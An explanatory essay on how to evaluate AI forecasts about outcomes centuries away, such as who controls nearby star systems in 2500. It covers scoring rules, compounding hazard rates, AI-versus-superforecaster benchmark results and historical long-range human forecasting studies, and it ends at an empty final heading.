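# How to judge AI forecasts of outcomes centuries away

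## Why a forecast about the distant future is hard to check

An AI forecaster is a language model, alone or with search and other tools, that gives probabilities for future events. These systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that settle within months, and some people would like to ask them about events much further off. For example, someone might ask, "In the year 2500, will a single authority control most of the star systems within 100 light years of the Sun?" This question is about cosmic allocation, meaning who ends up controlling matter, energy and territory beyond Earth, and what they use them for. If an AI forecaster answers 10%, there is no obvious way to find out whether 2% or 40% would have been a better answer.

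The region in the question holds an estimated 9,600 to 9,800 star systems, so "most" means roughly 5,000. *The Fifth Catalogue of Nearby Stars (CNS5)* (Golovin, Reffert and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of 339 systems within 10 parsecs of the Sun (a parsec is about 3.26 light years). A sphere with a radius of 100 light years has about 29 times that volume, so at the same density it would hold about 9,800 systems. *The Likelihood of Hosting Undetected Brown Dwarfs in the Solar Vicinity* (Bakirova and Malkov, 2025) starts from 2,672 systems within 20 parsecs, which scales to about 9,600. Both counts include solitary brown dwarfs, objects too small to shine as ordinary stars do, so the question's writer would have to specify whether those count.

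People usually ask for forecasts about the distant future because decisions about space made within decades might fix outcomes for far longer, as *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues. That paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Almost all usable resources lie outside the solar system, so choices about who owns them are "decisions about almost everything that will ever happen", according to *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement and restricting grabs of off-world resources. Judging whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on forecasting what would happen without one. *Persistent Path-Dependence* also expects advanced AI to forecast over longer periods than people can, but it offers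 no test of that.

### How scoring normally works

A question resolves when its outcome becomes known, and the forecaster then gets a score. For yes-or-no questions a standard choice is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 70%:

- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

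A lower score is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Evaluators compare two forecasters by their average scores on the same questions.

The squaring matters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier's 1950 paper with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

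q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting p = q, which makes the first term zero. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from exaggerating to 90%. This makes the rule a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The plain gap between p and y, without the square, is not a proper scoring rule, because the same forecaster expects 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from claiming certainty.

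An average Brier score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating at all. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day, which is calibrated but little help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

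For example, suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes. One forecaster gives each question a 30% chance of yes and scores 0.21. Another gives 40 questions a 60% chance, of which 24 resolve yes, and the other 60 a 10% chance, of which 6 resolve yes. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster scores 0.15. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how to split an average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves. For the second forecaster, that is 0 − 0.06 + 0.21. The 30% rate of yes resolutions is realistic. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025, and 29% of them resolved yes.

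Calibration and discrimination are properties of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 10% about the year 2500 has neither, even after its outcome is known.

Even after the wait, one outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Each question yields only what Bosse and colleagues call "a single draw", in which the event either occurs or does not. Suppose the right probability for some event is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while a rival says 60%. The rival gets the better score if the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. If every question were like this one, the better forecaster's average lead would be 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take about 340 independent questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error, and the year-2500 question is only one.

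Asking many questions about the distant future only partly helps, because their answers tend to be correlated. If a single authority controls most systems within 100 light years in 2500, it probably also controls most of those within 80, so the two questions provide hardly more evidence than one. A single outcome can still discredit a forecast close to certainty, since someone who gave 99% and turned out wrong very likely made a mistake. But most honest forecasts about 2500 will be far from 0% or 100%, and one outcome provides almost no evidence about how good such a forecast was.

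### Small yearly risks over long periods

Forecasts over centuries often have a rate buried in them. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in one period, given that it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is f per year and stays the same, the chance that the event happens at some point within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The total is less than 100% because each year's 1% applies only to the cases in which the event has not already happened.

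Now suppose the event is a catastrophe that would rule out any interstellar authority, and count the 474 years from 2026 to 2500.

| Hazard per year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | By 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 38% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 61% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |

An error too small to detect on short-term questions can change which outcome seems more likely over centuries. A forecaster who puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% thinks humanity will probably avoid it until 2500, while one who puts the risk at 0.2% thinks humanity probably won't. Yet under either estimate, ten years of observation would almost certainly show no catastrophe.

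The formula also assumes that the hazard rate stays constant, and much of the argument about the long-term future is over whether it will. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out his worry that a long future is unlikely if the risk of extinction stays high. The standard answer is that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk drops. A hazard of 1% a year for 50 years, followed by no hazard, adds up to 39% by 2500, instead of the 99% that a constant hazard gives. Forethought gives reasons why the forces that have kept societies changing might weaken after advanced AI arrives. If so, past rates are a poor guide to later ones, and a forecaster who measured today's hazard perfectly could still be far out.

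### Three ways an outcome can be out of sight

The most obvious obstacle to checking a forecast about the year 2500 is that everyone now alive will probably be dead by then, so nobody who commissions the forecast, acts on it or trains the AI behind it will learn from the result. Someone in 2500 could still score it if a record survived and they were interested in doing so. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that technology developed with advanced AI will extend lifespans indefinitely, in which case some people alive today might see the result. Even then, it would come far too late to help anyone choose between forecasters now.

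Distance adds a further delay, since news travels no faster than light. At the start of 2500, an observer on Earth would see a system 100 light years away as it was in 2400. Half the volume in the question lies more than 79 light years away, so even if one authority held every nearer system, observers on Earth could not confirm a majority until about 2579. A complete count would have to wait until 2600. This century-long lag is short compared with the 474 years until 2500, but it would be longer for a larger region. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers an aggressor who conquers an inhabited galaxy, and notes that news of the conquest might take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies.

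Some outcomes can never be observed from Earth. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light emitted today from beyond a certain distance, called the event horizon, will never reach us. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies that appear in the Hubble Deep Field and similar pictures are now beyond that distance. We see them by light they emitted long ago, and we will never see them as they are now.

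People could travel outwards and observe from there, but that would not help those who stayed behind. Ord points out that travellers who pass half the distance to the event horizon can never return, and no signal they send after that point will reach home. These limits assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord notes that a different model could remove them.

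Death and distance make the year-2500 question hard to check, but in principle it will resolve, because it concerns events well inside the cosmic event horizon, about 16 billion light years away. No one on Earth will ever learn who ends up with the galaxies beyond that horizon, so a forecast about them can't be judged by any scheme that depends on eventually learning the answer.

### Physics, institutions and values

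A forecast of cosmic allocation bundles together claims of quite different kinds, and some are much easier to examine than others.

Claims about physical limits are the easiest to assess, because engineers and physicists can already argue about them with evidence. To hold a majority of the systems in the example, an authority that took the nearest ones first would have to reach out to about 79 light years. Ships that left in 2100 would need to average about 20% of the speed of light to get there by 2500, and a ship that left after about 2420 could not arrive in time at any speed. Energy may not be the bottleneck, since Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way. That leaves open whether anyone can build a craft that survives the trip, slows down and sets up industry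 at the other end.

Claims about institutions are harder to check. A message from Earth to the edge of the region and back takes 200 years. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* makes the general point that government beyond Earth will have to work without instant communication. This delay does not rule out a single authority over 5,000 systems. *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes putting a superintelligent AI in every settled system to enforce one short universal code and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the AI. Inhabitants would otherwise govern themselves.

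One could argue either way about whether that would count as "a single authority" in control, and the forecast might swing from 5% to 50% depending on which answer the question's author had in mind. Such ambiguity is already a problem for short-term questions. Bosse and colleagues report that about 8% of those on Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform, are annulled. The problem is much worse for questions about institutions that do not exist yet.

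Claims about values concern what the people or AI systems in charge want, and therefore what they do with the stars. Values and institutions can change independently. An authority could keep its name and laws while its purposes changed completely, and Ord warns that a civilisation's values might drift so far that we would be tempted to say another civilisation had replaced it. Conversely, thousands of independent systems could all share the same values.

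Values are also difficult to observe, even with good instruments and plenty of time. Forethought describes two traders in different galaxies, each of whom has promised to run certain simulated minds for the other. From space, computers running the promised minds would plausibly look about the same as computers running something else. Many of the questions people care about most have this problem, though the year-2500 question avoids it by asking only about control.

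It helps to ask a forecaster for the probability of each step as well as the total. A 10% forecast could come from a 50% chance that people or their machines settle the region in time and a 20% chance of a single authority if they do, or from chances of 12.5% and 80%. Two forecasters with those views would give the same total despite disagreeing widely about both steps, and evidence about spacecraft would change their totals by very different amounts.

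Researchers can run several checks before 2600. They can score a forecaster's record on questions that have already resolved, or run backtests, in which a forecaster without knowledge of later events predicts outcomes that the testers already know. They can write intermediate questions, which resolve soon and whose answers should change the probability of the distant outcome. They can also test whether a forecaster's probabilities together obey the rules of probability, score forecasters against one another, and audit the reasoning behind a forecast.

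## What AI forecasters achieve on questions that resolve within months

The best-known claim for AI forecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), which reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Superforecasters are people selected for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. ForecastBench is an ongoing competition in which forecasters answer questions before anyone knows the outcome.

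### ForecastBench and the parity finding

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates using data that other organisations keep up to date, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. A typical one asks whether violence in a region will increase over a given period. The other half are market questions, about events that people are already betting on or forecasting on one of four platforms. One example is "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?"

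Forecasts are scored as questions resolve, and a new system's results on dataset questions appear on a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days. In July, 17 submissions on that leaderboard ranked above the superforecasters. The main leaderboard also includes market questions, and it adds new systems only after 50 days because early rankings are unstable. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill in some ways, since dataset questions reward looking up many numbers.

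Cassi AI built the leading system on the main board. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them. In the test of parity, if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The data therefore cannot rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show it either.

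The human forecasts in this comparison date from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data. The AI systems answered different questions later. To compare the groups, the organisers adjust for difficulty, which on market questions means subtracting the market's Brier score. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220, on newer questions.

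That comparison assumes that beating the market by a given amount is as hard now as it was in 2024. The adjustment underrates the newer systems if markets have become more accurate since then, and overrates them if markets have become less accurate. Dominus checked whether an unusual mix of close calls and near-certainties in the human questions had distorted the result, and found that correcting for it changed the result little. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the extrapolation gets less reliable over time.

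Critics have called the human baseline both too weak and too strong. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasts, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated, although they normally rely on discussion and revision. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which is itself a small crowd of models. The organisers planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 that would settle some of these objections, but no results seem to be out as of early December.

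### FutureEval

Metaculus has a more recent human baseline from FutureEval, a competition between bots and ten professional forecasters, called Pros, whom it picks for their past accuracy. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 round, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions and the Pros forecast 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their scores on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect which bots it picked. It then pooled those bots' forecasts on the shared questions.

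On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is

100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to whatever actually happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each season's average into an example. It shows the probability the bot team would have given to an event that happened, if the Pros gave it 70%.

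| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability where Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The Pros' lead of 0.26 points per question is tiny compared with the variation between questions (two-sided p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so a real lead of 6 points for either side would also fit the data. The change since spring is not significant either. The big improvement came between mid-2025 and the beginning of 2026.

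The bots that matched the Pros on FutureEval were a selected team. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots from the summer, they scored −12.08 against the Pros, and four of the ten Pros each beat every individual bot. An arbitrary AI forecaster is therefore likely to do worse than the result in the bottom row of the table.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete alongside the public, also look good for AI. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found that AI agents held five of the top ten places that August, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Rankings like these depend heavily on who counts as a competitor. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who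 forecast more than three quarters of the questions.

### Leaked answers

Live competitions are slow, so many researchers rely on backtests, in which a model forecasts past events from after its training data supposedly ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways these backtests go wrong.

The simplest problem is that information about the outcome reaches the model. Models sometimes seem to have information about events after their official cutoff date, and search engines handle date limits badly. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. The pages may have been that old, but a search engine in 2018 would have been unlikely to rank them so high. A forecaster who saw those results could guess that something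 was going to happen there. Information about later events also leaks into models trained only on old text.

A forecaster can also deduce some answers from a question's inclusion in a backtest. Suppose someone in 2021 wrote the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" and a researcher uses it for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published question set, and at least 10% of another, allowed this kind of shortcut. In a third set, generated by a model from news articles, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

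The same problem arises when someone collects long-range questions and scores the ones that have resolved so far. The question "Will a probe reach another star system before 2500?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Scoring a collection of such questions in 2100 would therefore count only those where the event had already happened.

ForecastBench and FutureEval mostly avoid leaked outcomes because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, but luck can still affect their rankings. Many questions in a given year depend on the same few events, such as a US presidential election. A forecaster who treats one result as certain will do very well about half the time and very badly otherwise. Paleka and colleagues argue that, with hundreds of entries, the one that ranks first has probably been overconfident about outcomes that happened to occur.

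### Copying the market

The harder problem for ForecastBench is that a model can do well on its market questions by repeating the market's price, which is already a good forecast. Every forecaster, human or AI, sees the price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

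ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the market price, which shows how much the price helps them. Its leaderboard uses an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. According to Dominus, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' forecasts were slightly worse than the price they were given. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

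Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market and corrected for the fact that, with so many tests, some entries will look good by luck. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without it, the only two entries significantly better than the market were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

Dominus thinks it is fair to read those two results without correcting for selection, because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks before. That seems right for the superforecasters. But Cassi's system drew attention because it was already leading the table, on much the same data, so its result is still partly due to selection.

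The test is also a little harsher than suggested by its headline claim that no entry demonstrably beat the price it was shown. The test scores each entry against the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate (an average Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the older price), so someone who copied the older price exactly would appear to lose to the market. On the leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries beat the older price, though that count involves no significance test. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right reference because systems on this leaderboard have tools and can look things up.

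The best systems may add something to the market's forecast, but most add nothing. Good Judgment describes a similar result from the Financial Times, which tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

This matters for forecasts about the year 2500, which have no liquid market to draw on. The basic models did poorly without one, scoring 51.5, but they also lacked the search tools and elaborate procedures of the top systems. FutureEval's results are more reassuring, because its bots nearly matched the Pros' forecasts without seeing them, although they could look up public markets on related events.

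### Where accuracy falls off

Accuracy also varies by topic. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from early 2025 without letting them search. GPT-5 answered 84% of the geopolitics questions correctly, 68% of the technology questions and 52% of the sports questions. With only 25 questions per topic, each figure could easily be off by 15 points or more, but the gap between geopolitics and sports is probably real.

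Giving the models news articles helped in some areas and hurt in others. GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% in finance, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% in entertainment. In one case, a model correctly predicted with confidence that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. These are all 2025 models, and later ones may be less easily misled.

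An overall score mostly reflects performance on the topics with the most questions. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions in which 52% concern security and defence and 4% concern science and technology. Nearly all the security and defence questions were generated from one database of armed conflict.

The worst failures are on questions about AI itself. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, was also produced with AI and followed in November.

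One such miss is weak evidence, but it fits a pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of predictions, mostly made by people, and nearly all the misses were underestimates.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
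| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of a Millennium Problem. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

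These misses largely reflect one mistake, expecting slower AI progress, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Todd explains part of the mistake by saying that progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasting habits may have contributed too. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most short-term questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved no. But it is bad advice when something is changing fast, and it helps little with a date centuries away, when much of today's status quo will be gone. A forecast of who controls 5,000 star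 systems in 2500 depends heavily on how fast technology develops, which is close to the subject on which forecasters have recently done worst.

Alexander also says that the AI systems of about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first.

### How much the record covers

By August 2026 ForecastBench had collected 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions, over 33 rounds. The total is large because hundreds of entries answered the same questions, and no AI entry accounted for more than 3,076 of the forecasts. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so by the market's estimate they were nearly settled. The superforecasters were scored on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions. FutureEval's spring season compared AI forecasters with the Pros on 99 questions,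 all of which opened after 7 January and resolved by the end of May.

Nobody has scored a live AI forecast over decades, because language models capable of making one have existed for only a few years. The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions in July 2024, so even a forecast made then and scored now would have a horizon of less than two and a half years. The year-2500 question has a horizon about 200 times as long.

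## What happened when human forecasts over decades were scored

AI forecasters have no record over decades, but people have long made forecasts that far ahead, and many of the target dates have passed. Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead had been in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Muehlhauser worked, wanted to know how much to rely on long-range forecasts when making grants. The main conclusion was that the old forecasts are very hard to learn from.

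### Why most old forecasts are hard to score

Many forecasts made decades ago are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks how many services count as "many", and whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count as "high-IQ". By contrast, anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000.

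Even a precise forecast is hard to check unless someone collects the right data. Another forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources, but neither had figures for 2000, so they had to guess from figures for other years.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we usually can't check their calibration. Most forecasts also had no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, to show how hard the questions were. Without one, we can't tell whether a forecaster who was often right had predicted only obvious things.

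Muehlhauser's remaining reasons concern how people ran these exercises. Nobody involved in even the most prominent ones seems to have checked the results later, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Few exercises could show why one method did better than another. It was also unclear how closely any of the exercises resembled a foundation's forecasts.

Open Philanthropy commissioned its own study, which aimed to score at least 400 long-range forecasts. The scorers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which caused another problem. For example, a 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which seems fairly close, but the scorers marked the forecast wrong because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusion from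 the study.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2017) describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts rate the list. By their average ratings, about 45% of the predictions had come true. The most accurate included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the least accurate included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

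Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether 45% is a good result, but Kahn and Wiener seem to have been very overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. That statement is ambiguous, but they listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately, at odds equivalent to probabilities of 17% to 83%, and Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list more than 83%. If they gave each item 90%, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. A more charitable reading puts their probabilities at 65% or higher, but even at 65% each they would have scored 0.29.

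### Bombs and borders over 25 years

The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Expert Political Judgment project collected probabilities from specialists in world politics. Tetlock's 2005 book on the project mostly covered horizons of up to five years. On the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces, experts' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes at one to two years and about 13% at longer horizons, usually three to five years. People often cite the book for the claim that experts' accuracy falls towards chance by five years, but the decline was smaller than that suggests.

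The project had also asked a few questions with 25-year horizons, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers. Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For each country on a list, they gave the probability that it would officially declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change, either because a region broke away or neighbouring states moved the line between them.

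Forecasters counted as experts if they said they had worked or published on the subject. By that standard there were four proliferation experts in 1988, and eleven proliferation experts and nine border experts in 1997. The others were well-educated generalists.

Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 proliferation questions and 9 of the 40 border questions resolved yes. The five proliferation cases involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years and India was on it in 1988. The table gives the Brier scores. Its "base rate" column shows what a forecaster would have scored by assigning every question the percentage that resolved yes, which nobody could have known in advance.

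| Subject and horizon | Changed | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

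Across all horizons, experts scored 0.034 on proliferation and non-experts 0.057. On borders, experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance.

The proliferation experts did better than non-experts mostly because they were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. The experts were still wrong about some countries, including Iran. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, lists their average 25-year forecast for Iran as 52%.

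The reply also reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that changed than to a randomly chosen case that didn't. For proliferation experts, this fell only from 98% at 5 years to 97% at 25, while for border forecasters it fell from 86% to 75%. The table shows a similar decline for the border forecasters, whose error was about a third lower than the base-rate forecaster's at 5 years but only about an eighth lower at 25.

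Averaging several people's forecasts reduced the error, and it helped most at 25 years.

### How forecasters added up risk

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people raised their probabilities sensibly as the horizon grew. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening within 5 years. If the hazard rate stays constant, the chance is 36% within 10 years and 67% within 25. Someone who adds 20 percentage points for each additional 5 years gets 40% and 100% instead.

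On average, the forecasts were 8 percentage points away from the correct formula's result and 10 points away from the result of simple addition. But most people whose 5-year forecast was 10% or more did not raise it enough for the longer horizons, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first number.

The proliferation experts came closest to the formula, and Tetlock and colleagues take this as a sign that coherent reasoning and accuracy go together. The evidence for this is thin, because across both subjects, expertise did not significantly predict how closely people followed the formula (p = 0.31). A forecaster who expects the hazard rate to change also has good reason to depart from the formula.

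### Scoring against histories that nearly happened

Events turned out only one way, so a forecaster's score depends partly on luck. To see how much, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if some events had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb between 2008 and 2022, the proliferation experts' advantage over non-experts would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then also built bombs, the advantage would have shrunk slightly. If Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, experts and non-experts would still have been about equal at forecasting border changes.

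In 1997 the forecasters also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts said 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while non-experts said 13% and 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06. If someone had done so by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. This comparison rests on a single outcome, so it shows very little about which group understood the risk better.

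The same people also gave probabilities of nuclear use within 100 years, a question that will resolve in 2097. The experts' average was 40% and the non-experts' was 42%, so knowing which group did better over 25 years doesn't help anyone choose between them. Forecasts varied much more with people's views on nuclear deterrence. Those who considered it fragile gave much higher probabilities than those who considered it robust (the correlation between robustness and risk was −0.77), and the evidence so far cannot settle which view is right.

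### Radical skeptics and moderate meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues present their results as a contest between two schools of thought. Radical skeptics think long-range political forecasting is futile because tiny events can change the course of history and nobody can measure them all. They attribute any apparent success to luck. Moderate meliorists agree that most things are harder to predict further into the future, but they think some subjects stay predictable for decades and some people are better at predicting them.

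Tetlock and colleagues largely accept the objection that the questions were easy and the period was calm. They chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a chance. They also admit that the samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters had to rush, spending about a minute on each country. The forecasters could only answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

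The experts still do better when the comparison includes only the countries that built a bomb, or those countries plus Iran. Their advantage therefore doesn't come only from ruling out countries that were never likely to build one, which is a good reply to the objection that the questions were easy. But this narrower comparison covers only three or four countries.

The statistician Nassim Taleb, whom Tetlock and colleagues cite as a skeptic, has a different objection. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) responds to an earlier paper by Tetlock's group. It argues that expert judgment fails to reflect tail risk, meaning the risk of rare and extreme events, and that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods for assessing it. For example, a yes-or-no question about war has the same answer whether the war kills thousands of people or billions.

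Tetlock and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which penalizes forecasters much more for dismissing something that then happens. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for one who gave it 10%. Under the logarithmic rule, their penalties are 4.6 and 2.3. Even with a better scoring rule, we can't learn anything from the scores about a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

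Tetlock and colleagues want skeptics and meliorists to bet in advance on how much expertise will help, so that neither school can claim victory whatever the results. Skeptics might predict that experts' advantage beyond five years will be zero, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and meliorists might predict 0.2, give or take 0.15. The actual advantage was 0.4 on proliferation, which is hard to reconcile with the skeptics' bet, and about zero on borders, which fits it well. It seems that some political outcomes can be forecast 25 years ahead, but two subjects are far too few to show how common such outcomes are.

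### Why the trend cannot simply be extended

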